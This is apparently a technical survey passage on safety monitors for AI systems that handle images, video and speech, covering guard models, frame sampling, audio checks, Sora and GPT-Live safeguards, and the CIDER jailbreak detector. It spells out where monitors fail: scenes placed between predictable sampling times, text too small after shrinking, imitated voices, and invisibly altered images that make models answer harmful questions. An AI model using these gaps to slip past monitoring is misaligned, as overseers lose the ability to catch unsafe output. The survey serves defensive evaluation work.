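OmniGuard tested the value of explanations by training a second copy of its 7-billion-parameter model on labels alone. Adding explanations raised the average F1 from 74.0 to 75.2 on images and from 79.8 to 81.4 on video. The paper's text and table disagree on the image results, and the table gives a slightly smaller gain. Explanations mattered more on tests that pair video or sound with text, where training on labels alone made the model less accurate than it had been before this training, while training with explanations made it more accurate.

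Reasoning before the verdict adds delay. If a guard model writes 100 tokens a second, GuardReasoner-Omni's average of 177 tokens takes 1.8 seconds, ProGuard's average of 52 takes half a second, and a verdict alone takes a few hundredths of a second. The voice assistant in the earlier example needs 800 milliseconds to produce its first sound. A check as long as ProGuard's could run during that time without users noticing, but one as long as GuardReasoner-Omni's would add almost a second of silence. A gain of one or two points doesn't justify that delay in live speech, though it does where users expect to wait.

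Some models can give a quick verdict and still provide an explanation. According to Zhu, Liu and colleagues, YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model for text, gives an initial verdict with its first token and writes an explanation only on demand. The same design would suit images, because the verdict is enough to decide whether to block an image, and only a reviewer needs the explanation.

Reviewers should not assume that those reasons are accurate. The larger models that wrote the training explanations for OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni were given the correct label and had to justify it. Yang and colleagues found that a model invented more details when it explained a label it had been given than when it explained its own prediction. GuardReasoner-Omni's developers had another model check whether the training explanations were faithful to the input. That should help, but it does not test the explanations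 that the finished model writes.

### Writing inside pictures

One stored case in Yang and colleagues' system is a photo of a hand with a pill bottle that has the word "Drugs" written on it. The model classed the photo as illegal activity, and its explanation included the word. Without the word, the picture would show somebody taking medicine.

A classifier that recognises scenes may entirely miss a word written in an image. Guard models can read to some extent, but they often work on shrunken images, where small letters can become illegible. GuardReasoner-Omni's training capped still images at about 1.6 million pixels and video frames at about 50,000. Shrinking a high-definition video frame to fit that lower limit reduces letters 40 pixels high to 6 pixels, a size few people could read.

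Reading text out of a picture should be a separate step. Text-recognition software searches the full-size image for areas that look like writing, cuts them out and converts them into characters. A text monitor can then apply the rules it already uses for typed messages. The operator should also pass the words to the guard model along with the picture, because a word's meaning can depend on where it appears, as with "Drugs" on a pharmacy sign. This step adds time and fails on untidy handwriting, curved labels and faint lettering, so an empty result does not prove that a picture contains no words.

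### Choosing frames from a video

A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 pictures. Checking all of them is rarely affordable, so monitors take samples. Suppose an unsafe scene lasts 0.5 seconds, the monitor checks one frame every 2 seconds, and the classifier has 90% recall on single frames. The chance that a sampled frame falls inside the scene is 0.5 / 2 = 25%, and the chance of detection is

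0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5%

Even a perfect classifier would raise the chance of detection only to 25%. Checking a frame every second doubles the original chance to 45%, and checking every half second raises it to 90% but takes four times the original computation.

Sampling a fixed number of frames misses more in long videos. GuardReasoner-Omni tested several image-based guard models on 16 evenly spaced frames per video. That is one frame about every 0.6 seconds in a ten-second clip, but one every 37.5 seconds in a ten-minute video, where the chance of catching the half-second scene drops to 1.2%. The paper's own model was trained on one frame per second, up to a limit of 128. For a ten-minute video, that gives one frame every 4.7 seconds and a chance of just under 10%. Someone who can predict the sampling times can also place a scene between them, so the monitor should start sampling at a random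 point.

Checking more frames per video raises more false alarms. In the 16-frame tests, a video counted as unsafe if any one of its frames was classified as unsafe. If 2% of harmless frames were misclassified and the errors were independent, 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28% of harmless videos would raise an alarm. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same error, but the operator still needs to measure false alarms per video.

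Some dangers are visible only across several frames. Each frame of a video that teaches viewers to assemble a weapon may show only hands and ordinary parts, so a monitor has to process the frames together to recognise the sequence. GuardReasoner-Omni does this. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 90 on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, while its image-based predecessor scored 76 with the 16-frame method. However, the new model had trained on data from UCF-Crime. On a collection of genuine and debunked user videos that was not among its training sources, it led by only 69 to 63.

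Specialised video models also remain competitive. SafeWatch, which its developers have not released, reports an accuracy of 96.4% on UCF-Crime and 79.8% on the user videos, compared with 89.7% and 57.4% for GuardReasoner-Omni. HolmesVAU, which concentrates its sampling on the parts of a video that look abnormal, matched GuardReasoner-Omni on violent scenes and scored lower on the other two collections.

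### Sora 2's checks

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company combined these methods in its video generator. Classifiers first examined the prompt, including any uploaded picture, and could stop the request before the model made anything. After generation, automated systems scanned frames of the video, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. Classifiers for child abuse material and a guard model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies could then block the finished video. Users were already waiting for their video, so a few seconds of reasoning added little to the wait.

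OpenAI tested the output checks with thousands of prompts testers had designed to get unsafe results. It ran them through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then measured what percentage of unsafe videos the checks blocked and what percentage of harmless ones they let through. The false-block rates in the table are 100% minus the percentage of harmless videos let through.

| Type of content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
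|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

About one violent video in 20 got past the output checks. The self-harm check missed the fewest unsafe videos but also blocked the most harmless ones. OpenAI measured these rates itself, using prompts written to defeat the filters, which do not represent ordinary use. The prompt check would have stopped some requests earlier, so a smaller share of unsafe requests may have succeeded in the product.

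OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) confirms that the checks covered multiple frames of each video. Neither document gives the interval between frames, so outsiders can't calculate how likely the checks were to miss a brief scene. The transcript covered speech but not the screams and other sounds that AudioGuard was built to catch. By March 2026 OpenAI also let users animate photos of real people if they declared that they had those people's consent. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos, but a user's declaration doesn't prove that the people in the photos consented.

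Sora is no longer available. OpenAI announced its closure the day after publishing that account of its safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to a shortage of computing power. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for developers' access. In October, *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026) described the closure as worldwide.

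Sora may become available again through another company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI is discussing access with a startup that makes video tools for filmmakers. It is unclear whether the startup would receive the model itself. If it did, it would need its own checks on prompts and finished videos, because OpenAI's checks run as separate software outside the model.

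### Harmless pictures that look harmful

OpenAI's figures do not show which kinds of harmless video its checks blocked. The averages for OmniGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni and ProGuard also do not separate surgical photos, paintings or war reporting from other harmless pictures. The independent evidence consists mostly of individual cases, which show that such errors happen but not how often.

Several known mistakes in automated image screening involve medical images. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google's software had flagged a father in San Francisco for photos of his toddler's groin, which he had taken for a doctor. The police found no crime, but Google did not give him his account back. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it detected nipples, although Instagram's rules allowed them in posts about breast cancer.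 The Oversight Board later cited the case in criticising automated removal without enough human review.

News pictures face the same risk, as the Board found in late 2023. After Hamas's attack on Israel, Meta had lowered the thresholds of its automated tools so that they removed content on weaker evidence. The tools removed an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and software also rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board selected the case. The Colombian cartoon is a documented example for artistic images, though in that case the mistake was in the list and the matching software worked as designed.

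Some errors of this kind come from the policy itself. ProGuard's list of unsafe content includes "Medical Scenes", which covers surgery and the treatment of injuries because such pictures can upset people. A guard model that follows this list will flag a surgeon's teaching photo, and the flag will be correct under the policy. An operator who serves hospitals or newsrooms can write an exception into the policy, which is easier than retraining a classifier. But an exception works only if the monitor can tell that it applies, and nothing in the photo of the toddler showed that a doctor had asked for it.

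## Screening speech and other sound

Speech-to-text software turns a recording into a transcript, which the operator can screen with its existing text monitor. The operator can instead run a classifier on the waveform, the sound measurements that make up the recording. This classifier can react to the screams and imitated voices that a transcript leaves out. But it needs labelled recordings of such sounds, which are expensive to collect, and it outputs only a score, with no transcript for a reviewer to read.

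### Judging the words or the sound

The two methods can share part of their computation. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, has an encoder that turns sound into embeddings and a decoder that turns the embeddings into words. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes a monitor that attaches a small safety classifier to the encoder, so the encoder runs only once for both the transcript and the verdict. The paper reports that a verdict takes 45 to 120 milliseconds, which is 60 to 70 percent faster than transcribing the speech and then checking the text. That speed would suit live conversation if the verdicts are accurate enough.

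A model that receives audio may still respond only to the words. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 voice systems from 11 vendors on requests where the words suggested a routine action but the audio called for a protective one. An order for wine in a child's voice would be one example. Overall, the systems took the routine action in 41% of these cases. In ordinary cases, they took an unnecessary protective action 12% of the time.

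When 23 of the systems received only their own transcripts, they took the routine action 54% of the time. The sound seems to have prevented some errors, but most remained. These systems were assistants rather than monitors, but a general audio model prompted to act as a guard model may make the same kind of error.

### When the transcript is wrong

Engineers measure transcription quality by the word error rate:

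word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

A low average error rate is weak evidence that a transcript preserves dangerous words, because the rate counts every word equally. If a user says "My ex has a gun" and the software writes "My ex has a gum", one word in five is wrong, an error rate of 20%, and the transcript has lost the only word that mattered to the monitor. Dropping "My" instead would produce the same error rate but lose almost no useful information.

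Unsafe speech may also be harder to transcribe. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two sizes of Whisper on the unsafe parts of synthetic conversations. The smaller model made more errors, in some cases nearly three times as many. The paper attributes this partly to the unsafe content itself, because converting text to speech had caused hardly any transcription errors in safe conversations. An operator who chooses the smaller model to save time may lose accuracy on the speech the monitor is meant to catch.

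Training the text monitor on faulty transcripts can make it more accurate. Kang and colleagues, who built AudioGuard, converted written examples into speech and back into text, then trained the monitor on the results, which contained typical transcription mistakes. On two sets of recordings, this reduced the average rate of wrong verdicts about the words from 8.3% to 5.2%.

Better transcripts don't correct a text classifier's own biases. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,954 recordings in English and Spanish. Annotators found that 21% of the transcripts were inaccurate and corrected them by hand. The corrections improved the overall F1 of text-based classifiers but had almost no effect on false positives for recordings that mention a group, such as a harmless sentence condemning a man for killing Jews. The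 classifiers had learned to associate the mention of certain groups with abuse.

The team also compared a classifier that received both the sound and the transcript with a closely related one that received only the transcript. The classifier with sound produced fewer false positives, and none on recordings that the annotators could not classify. The results only partly support Bell and colleagues' conclusion that access to speech reduces bias. Detoxify, which uses text alone, also had no false positives on the ambiguous recordings. And the classifier with sound had the lowest F1 of the four tested. Its precision was higher than that of the related text-only classifier, so its recall must have been lower, and some of the reduction in false positives may come from flagging fewer recordings.

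### How AudioGuard combines sound and words

AudioGuard uses both methods and keeps their results separate until the end.

1. **Sound scores.** A component called SoundGuard takes the waveform and gives each item on its list a score between 0 and 1. The list contains the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, a label for a child's voice and several kinds of harmful sound, such as gunfire, cries of distress and forced entry.
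2. **Transcript scores.** Meanwhile, a large version of Whisper transcribes any speech. TextGuard, a small language model that the team trained for this purpose, scores the transcript for 15 kinds of unsafe content, including fraud, self-harm and misinformation.
3. **Rules.** Each rule names some of these scores and sets a threshold for each one. The rule fires only if every named score reaches its threshold. AudioGuard checks the rules in order of priority and takes the action attached to the rule that fires, such as blocking the recording or sending it to a reviewer.

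In symbols, rule r fires when

sₖ ≥ τₖ for every sound k in the rule, and cₗ ≥ τₗ for every type of content l in the rule

where s is a sound score, c a transcript score and τ the threshold for that score.

Suppose a rule blocks misinformation in a public figure's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A recording in a finance minister's voice falsely announces that the banks will close tomorrow. SoundGuard scores the voice at 0.82 and TextGuard scores the misinformation at 0.64, so the rule fires. A second recording makes the same claim in a poorer imitation, and scores 0.46 for the voice and 0.97 for misinformation. The rule doesn't fire because the voice score is below 0.5, however high the misinformation score is. The operator would need another rule to catch this recording, perhaps one that sends any transcript scoring above 0.9 for misinformation to a reviewer.

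Requiring two components to flag a recording reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Suppose the components' errors are independent. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless recordings, the rule wrongly flags only 0.25% of them. But if each catches 90% of the recordings it should, the rule catches only 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

The separation makes AudioGuard easy to adapt. An operator can change a rule without retraining either component, and a voice-cloning service that only wants to reject recordings of public figures can run SoundGuard alone. The list of 6,000 voices is also a limitation. It doesn't include the voice of a victim's son, so if a fraudster imitated him, the monitor would have to recognise the fraud from the words.

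### AudioGuard's results

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models prompted to act as judges. Their main measure was joint accuracy, which counts a verdict as correct only if both the sound label and the content label are right. For recordings without speech, only the sound label counts.

| | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy, all seven test sets | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.672 |
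| The team's own three sets | 0.866 | 0.613 | 0.470 |
| The other four sets | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| Delay per recording | 1.423 s | 3.245 s | 2.542 s |

The team designed three of the seven test sets around the dangers AudioGuard detects. AudioGuard led Gemini 3 by 25 points on those three sets, but by only 4 points on the other four. Kang and Li also helped create AdvWave, one of those four. When AdvWave is excluded from the four, AudioGuard averages 0.850 and Gemini 3 averages 0.814.

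The gap on the team's own recordings comes mostly from naming voices. On its main set of speech recordings, Gemini 3 gave the right verdict on the content 93% of the time but labelled the speaker correctly only 36% of the time. The prompt asked each model to name any celebrity it heard. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, to protect privacy. If GPT-Audio has similar training, some of its errors may be refusals. An operator who needs to recognise public figures would still need a tool like SoundGuard, but the scores don't show that general models can't tell voices apart.

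Some of the figures also contradict each other. On recordings made with the ElevenLabs voice generator, AudioGuard has a joint accuracy of 0.890, while SoundGuard alone has 0.790. This is impossible under the stated definition, because a verdict can't be right on both counts more often than on one of them. Gemini 3's figures have a similar discrepancy on another set. Until someone resolves these contradictions or repeats the tests, a lead of 4 points is too small to rely on.

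The delays are not directly comparable either. Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics card but reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so those two times include network delay. Even AudioGuard's 1.423 seconds is long for a conversation. If AudioGuard checked a spoken question while an assistant took 800 milliseconds to produce its first sound, holding the reply until the check finished would add 623 milliseconds.

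### Accents, languages and noise

Most published tests use clear speech, often from a voice generator. To test how noise affects AudioGuard, Kang and colleagues mixed one of ten background recordings into each item of their main speech set. Joint accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.793. This loss is modest, but ten recordings can't represent all the background noise in places like kitchens, cars and railway stations.

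The difference between languages is much larger. The team trained TextGuard only on English, then tested it on translations into 16 other languages, read aloud by a voice generator. Its F1 was 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French, 0.621 in Chinese and 0.562 in Hindi. Training on English improved the results in every language, which Kang and colleagues describe as strong transfer between languages. But in 13 of the 16, the trained model still did worse than the untrained model in English. Faulty translations may explain part of the gap. Even so, an operator with Hindi-speaking users should not assume that the English figure applies to them.

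Evidence on accents is thinner. Bell and colleagues cite earlier research showing that speech recognition produces worse transcripts for some accents, and a monitor that relies on transcripts would inherit those errors. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in how consistently it refused unsafe requests. That test measured the assistant's behaviour, and a monitor could do worse on the same voices. OpenAI also used synthetic speech, which it acknowledged may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. An operator would need reliably labelled recordings of its own users to measure a monitor's recall by accent.

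### How many words get through

With live speech, the user hears the reply while the monitor is still checking it. Suppose the assistant speaks 2.5 words a second. The monitor judges a window of 2 seconds of sound and needs another 0.5 seconds to compute the result. If a dangerous statement begins at the start of a window, the user hears

words heard = speaking rate × max(0, window + computing time − buffer)

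where the buffer is the time by which the operator delays playback. Without a buffer this is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, or about six words. That is enough for "Yes, you can mix them safely."

A 1-second buffer cuts two or three words, lowering the figure to 3.75, but the user would still hear "Yes, you can". It also delays every reply by a second, including harmless ones. Stopping the sentence completely would take a 2.5-second buffer, long enough for many users to repeat the question. Without a buffer, shortening the window to half a second would let only two or three words through, but the monitor would have to judge about one word at a time.

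A monitor has more time to check a spoken reply if the model generates the words faster than it speaks them. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, describes checks that run on the transcript of the reply as it grows, by default every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete. At about six characters a word, including the space, 100 characters are roughly 17 words, or 7 seconds of speech. If the model generates text at three times speaking speed, those 17 words are ready after 2.3 seconds. If the check takes another half second, the user will have heard seven words when it finishes, and the monitor can still stop the other ten.

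Short replies don't benefit from the 100-character rule. "Yes, you can mix them safely." has 29 characters, so the check runs only once the transcript is complete. At the same speeds, the alarm would come after 1.3 seconds and three words. Developers can run the checks more often, but this takes more computation and bases each verdict on less text.

Checking the user's speech before the model answers takes extra work. OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide*, which covers the Python version of the same toolkit, states that live voice agents support checks only on the output. A separate model transcribes the user's speech, and the text can arrive after the reply has begun. OpenAI warns that this transcript is "a rough guide" and may differ from what the voice model understood. A developer can switch off automatic replies and check the question before asking the model to respond, but the user then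 has to wait for the transcript. OpenAI also runs its own classifiers on developers' voice sessions and can halt conversations that violate its rules, according to *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026).

GPT-Live complicates screening further because it can listen and speak at the same time, so a conversation no longer divides neatly into questions and answers. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still require separate messages, so the server constructs them from partial transcripts and timing. The wording of the newest message, and even its recorded speaker, can change as more speech arrives.

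A monitor that uses the provisional version may attribute the user's words to the assistant and raise an alarm over a threat the assistant never made, but one that waits for the final version reacts later. Uberti and Malkani describe this as a trade-off between freshness and certainty but do not specify which version the safety checks use. They also minimized buffering throughout the system to preserve the rhythm of conversation, which leaves little room for a long safety delay.

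### From GPT-4o's voice check to GPT-Live

OpenAI already combined transcript and audio screening in 2024. For GPT-4o, it ran its text moderation model on transcripts of both the user's speech and the reply, and it built filters to block music in the output. A classifier checked the sound itself for unapproved voices and stopped the reply if it found one. The test material included other approved voices, recordings of people and cases in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt.

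Besides the 100% recall, OpenAI reported a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in the English test. But precision depends on how common the problem is. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the English figures would imply a false positive rate of about 4%. If the voice went wrong in only one real conversation in 10,000, a classifier with that rate would cut off more than 400 harmless conversations for each real case. OpenAI did not publish the mix of its test material, so the true false positive rate may be far lower. It acknowledged that its moderation could disconnect more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English.

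OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how GPT-Live also uses predefined voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI has not published precision and recall for these safeguards, as it did for GPT-4o. Developers have had access to GPT-Live-1 since September, with a wider choice of voices and the option to apply for a custom one, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A check for wrong voices therefore also has to account for which voice each customer may use.

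Since 31 July, OpenAI has added a watermark to supported GPT-Live audio and offered a tool to detect it. Another service could use the tool to recognise recordings from OpenAI's products, but the tool would not identify a voice cloned with other software.

GPT-Live's safeguards can respond in several ways, from steering the reply to ending the call, which makes false alarms less harmful. Unnecessarily showing a helpline number on the screen is a small nuisance, so the operator can do it on weaker evidence than it would need to end the call. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) also describes monitors for conversations about biological or chemical weapons, which can end the call or degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notification about signs of possible self-harm.

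OpenAI tested the models with two sets of difficult prompts. The production set came from real conversations that users had agreed to share. For the synthetic set, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are better.

| Topic | Production: old | Production: new | Synthetic: old | Synthetic: new |
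|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

OpenAI built the production set around cases that the old models had not handled ideally, which puts the predecessor at a disadvantage. OpenAI warns that neither set reflects how often problems occur in ordinary use. For the production set, the company transcribed the recordings before generating the replies, and it is unclear from the system card whether the model received the sound or only the text.

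These scores measure how safely the model responds, not how many unsafe replies the monitor catches. Suppose a score of 0.97 means that 970 of 1,000 replies were safe. The monitor's recall is 80% if it stops 24 of the other 30 and 10% if it stops 3, but the score is 0.97 in both cases. The red teamers, people OpenAI asked to provoke unsafe behaviour, didn't measure recall either, because they worked with the system-level safeguards switched off.

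*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that four text guard models caught a larger share of the requests that a model refused than of those it answered. A monitor's recall on all unsafe requests can therefore overstate its recall on the ones the model answers, so an operator should measure recall separately on the unsafe replies that the model produces.

GPT-Live-1's lowest score on the production set, 0.82, was for emotional reliance. It had dropped from 0.88, though OpenAI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. A check on a few seconds of speech is poorly suited to detecting emotional reliance, which can develop over weeks of conversations that each appear harmless. OpenAI is adding longer-term measurement after launch.

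## Checking one channel against another

The monitors described so far judge whether a picture, recording or text is unsafe, while a cross-channel check tests whether two channels agree as they should. If an assistant receives a photo of bleach and says "That's vinegar", neither the photo nor the sentence breaks a policy, so a monitor can detect the danger only by comparing them. AudioGuard's rules also use two kinds of evidence, but they require both scores to be high and never compare one with the other.

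Cross-channel checks share a common form. The monitor works out what one channel implies about another, measures how far the other channel departs from that, and raises an alarm if the gap is too large:

alarm if D(g(a), b) > τ

where a and b are the contents of the two channels, g(a) is what the first implies about the second, D measures the disagreement and τ is the threshold. For the photo, g could be software that reads the label. D could be 0 if the reply names the same product and 1 if it names another.

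### Measuring disagreement with embeddings

Many pairs of channels can't be reduced to a product name, so monitors often compare embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, introduced in the CLIP example, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings pictured as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the arrows don't affect it.

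In that example, the photo of the bleach, with embedding (3, 4), had a similarity of 0.96 to the correct caption. Suppose the wrong answer, "This is vinegar", has the embedding (12, 5). Its similarity to the photo is (36 + 20)/(5 × 13) = 0.86. If disagreement is 1 minus similarity, it is 0.04 for the correct caption and 0.14 for the wrong answer, so a threshold of 0.10 catches the error.

The gap is narrow because both texts describe a household liquid. A correct answer in unusual wording could easily score 0.86 too, and the same threshold would then raise a false alarm. A monitor can avoid this by measuring how the similarity shifts when one of the channels changes.

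### CIDER and altered images

CIDER is a detector for pictures that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a model will answer a harmful question it would normally refuse. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that such a picture carries some of the question's harmful content. They compared five altered and five clean pictures with 40 harmful questions. For a given question, the altered pictures' embeddings were almost always more similar to the question's embedding than the clean pictures' were. But the similarities varied so much between questions that no single cut-off separated the two groups.

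Removing visual noise made the difference between altered and clean pictures clearer. Similarity to the question fell for altered pictures and changed less for clean ones. CIDER uses this effect in four steps.

1. It computes embeddings of the question and the picture with the encoders of LLaVA, an open model that handles images and text.
2. A denoiser, a network that removes visual noise, runs for 350 steps. CIDER computes a new embedding every 50 steps, which gives seven cleaned versions.
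3. It flags the picture if, for any cleaned version, sim(question, original) − sim(question, cleaned) > τ.
4. The system refuses flagged requests. Otherwise the model receives the original picture.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.04. A clean picture's similarity to the question is 0.26 before denoising and 0.25 at its lowest afterward, a drop of 0.01, so it passes. An altered picture's similarity falls from 0.20 to 0.13, a drop of 0.07, so CIDER flags it, even though the clean picture was closer to the question throughout.

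The team set τ so that 95% of clean pictures would pass. CIDER then detected 79.69% of 800 pairs of harmful questions and altered pictures. (That percentage matches 510 of 640 pairs but no whole number out of 800, so the actual test may have been smaller.) The 800 pairs came from 160 questions, or five pictures per question. If every question used the same five pictures, the test covered many questions but few alterations. CIDER's detection rate was 81% on a second set of questions and 94% on pictures from a second alteration method of the same general type.

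The team compared CIDER with JailGuard, which makes changed copies of an input and analyses how much the model's responses vary. JailGuard detected between 32% and 94% of the altered pictures, depending on the model.

| Detector | Altered pictures detected |
|---|---|
| JailGuard with InstructBLIP | 32.25% |
| JailGuard with LLaVA | 39.50% |
| JailGuard with MiniGPT4 | 69.50% |
| JailGuard with Qwen-VL | 77.50% |
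| JailGuard with GPT-4V | 94.00% |
| CIDER | 79.69% |

JailGuard relies on the model's own tendency to refuse, so it is least effective for models that seldom refuse, which need the most protection. It also took eight to nine times the normal processing time, while CIDER added about a second. If CIDER ran at the same time as the voice assistant, which takes 800 milliseconds to produce its first sound, a 1,020-millisecond check would add 220 milliseconds to the wait.

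### What CIDER costs, and how it did elsewhere

CIDER makes models much less useful for ordinary requests, lowering their scores by about 30% on MM-Vet, a set of everyday questions about pictures. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to outright refusals. When they gave the model the cleaned picture instead of having the request refused, the model kept almost all of its usefulness but lost much of the protection.

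A 30% loss is hard to reconcile with a threshold that passes 95% of clean pictures. If a refusal scores zero and refusals fall evenly across the questions, rejecting 5% of the pictures should lower the score by about 5%. The actual loss suggests that CIDER rejected closer to a third of ordinary requests.

How the team chose the threshold may explain the difference. The team paired the clean pictures with unrelated harmful questions, so there was little similarity between picture and question for denoising to remove. An ordinary question is usually about what the picture shows. If a user photographs a bottle and asks about its label, denoising may blur the label and lower the similarity, as it does for an altered picture. An operator should therefore set the threshold using real requests, with each question kept with its own picture.

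Outside tests have been much less favourable. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of CIDER and JailGuard on six types of attack. The tests measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score harmless inputs higher than attacks.

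| AUROC | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, average of six attack types | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| CIDER, the alteration method it was built on | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| JailGuard, average of six attack types | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Liang and colleagues' own detector, average | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The averages include attacks that CIDER was never meant to catch, but that does not explain the second row. If ordinary questions cause large drops in similarity, that would account for both the low AUROC and the lost usefulness. Liang and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, which uses the model's internal signals, so their figures need confirmation too. *JailDAM* (2025) provides some for JailGuard, although it also presents a rival method. It reports that JailGuard generally scored below 0.6 but reached about 0.8 on one dataset.

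*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) describes a test of CIDER on pictures of written text, in which CIDER stopped no additional attacks at any threshold and lowered ordinary usefulness by up to ten points. According to the paper, these scores predate a correction to its own implementation. Xu and colleagues had already said it was uncertain whether CIDER would work beyond its original type of alteration, and this result confirms that limit. A text reader is the more obvious tool for checking text in pictures.

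### Is the answer supported by the picture?

A model that describes a photo sometimes mentions objects that aren't there, an error known as hallucination. Detectors can look for this error by comparing two channels, the photo and the reply. Some use numbers that the model already computes while it writes, so they need little enough extra computation to run live. One type compares the embedding of each word with the embeddings of small patches of the photo. Another uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier word or patch influences the next word.

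*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such detectors on descriptions that six open models wrote of 5,000 photos. It also tested a rule that treats an object as more suspicious the later it appears in the description, without using the photo or the meaning of the words. With position measured relative to the length of the description, this rule had an average AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.813 for the best detector. The rule beat all seven detectors on both versions of LLaVA.

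Position is a useful signal because models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and guess more as they go on. To find out whether the detectors relied on position, the team deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the start. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with uninformative ones, which kept the object roughly where it was. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of position from the effect of lost context. Position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the change in the scores of the two attention-based detectors on the larger LLaVA model. For the two detectors that compare words with image patches, the shares were 20% and 67%.

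The team then swapped each photo for a blank grey image but kept the original description and the correct verdicts. A detector that uses the photo should then do no better than chance. On the same LLaVA model, the attention-based detectors performed almost as well as before, so they had barely been using the photo. Their performance fell close to chance when the team asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first.

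An operator can run the blank-image test on any monitor meant to compare a reply with a picture. The test is particularly important for short answers such as "That's vinegar", where the wrong product is the first and only object mentioned, so its position doesn't indicate an error.

These detectors also have the least advantage on errors like misread labels. Chen and colleagues separated hallucinations that persisted with the blank image, which probably came from learned language patterns, from those that depended on the photo. Detectors with access to the model's internal signals clearly beat simple measures of the model's confidence in each word on the hallucinations that persisted, but not on those that depended on the photo. If the model's internal representation of the label is wrong, a detector that reads the same representation will make the same mistake.

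Combining all seven detectors with word position raised the AUROC on the larger LLaVA model to 0.89, from 0.83 for position alone. Confidence in each word was a weak signal by itself but still improved the combined result.

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes a detector that compares the probability of an answer before and after masking the image, and combines both probabilities with changes in attention. Suppose the assistant gives "bleach" a probability of 0.70 with the photo and 0.10 without it. The photo clearly contributed to the answer. If the probability without the photo is 0.65, the assistant would have answered "bleach" almost regardless of the photo. This makes the answer suspect but doesn't prove it wrong, since a guess can be right. A photo can also contribute a great deal to a wrong answer if the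 assistant misreads it.

### Do the lips match the speech?

In suspected synthetic video, a monitor can compare the movement of the mouth with the sound. Older checks look for a general mismatch in timing, which modern video generators are built to avoid. Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, instead compare the two channels frame by frame, at 25 frames a second. For each moment t, their detector builds the list

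cₜ = [aₜ, vₜ, aₜ × vₜ, |aₜ − vₜ|]

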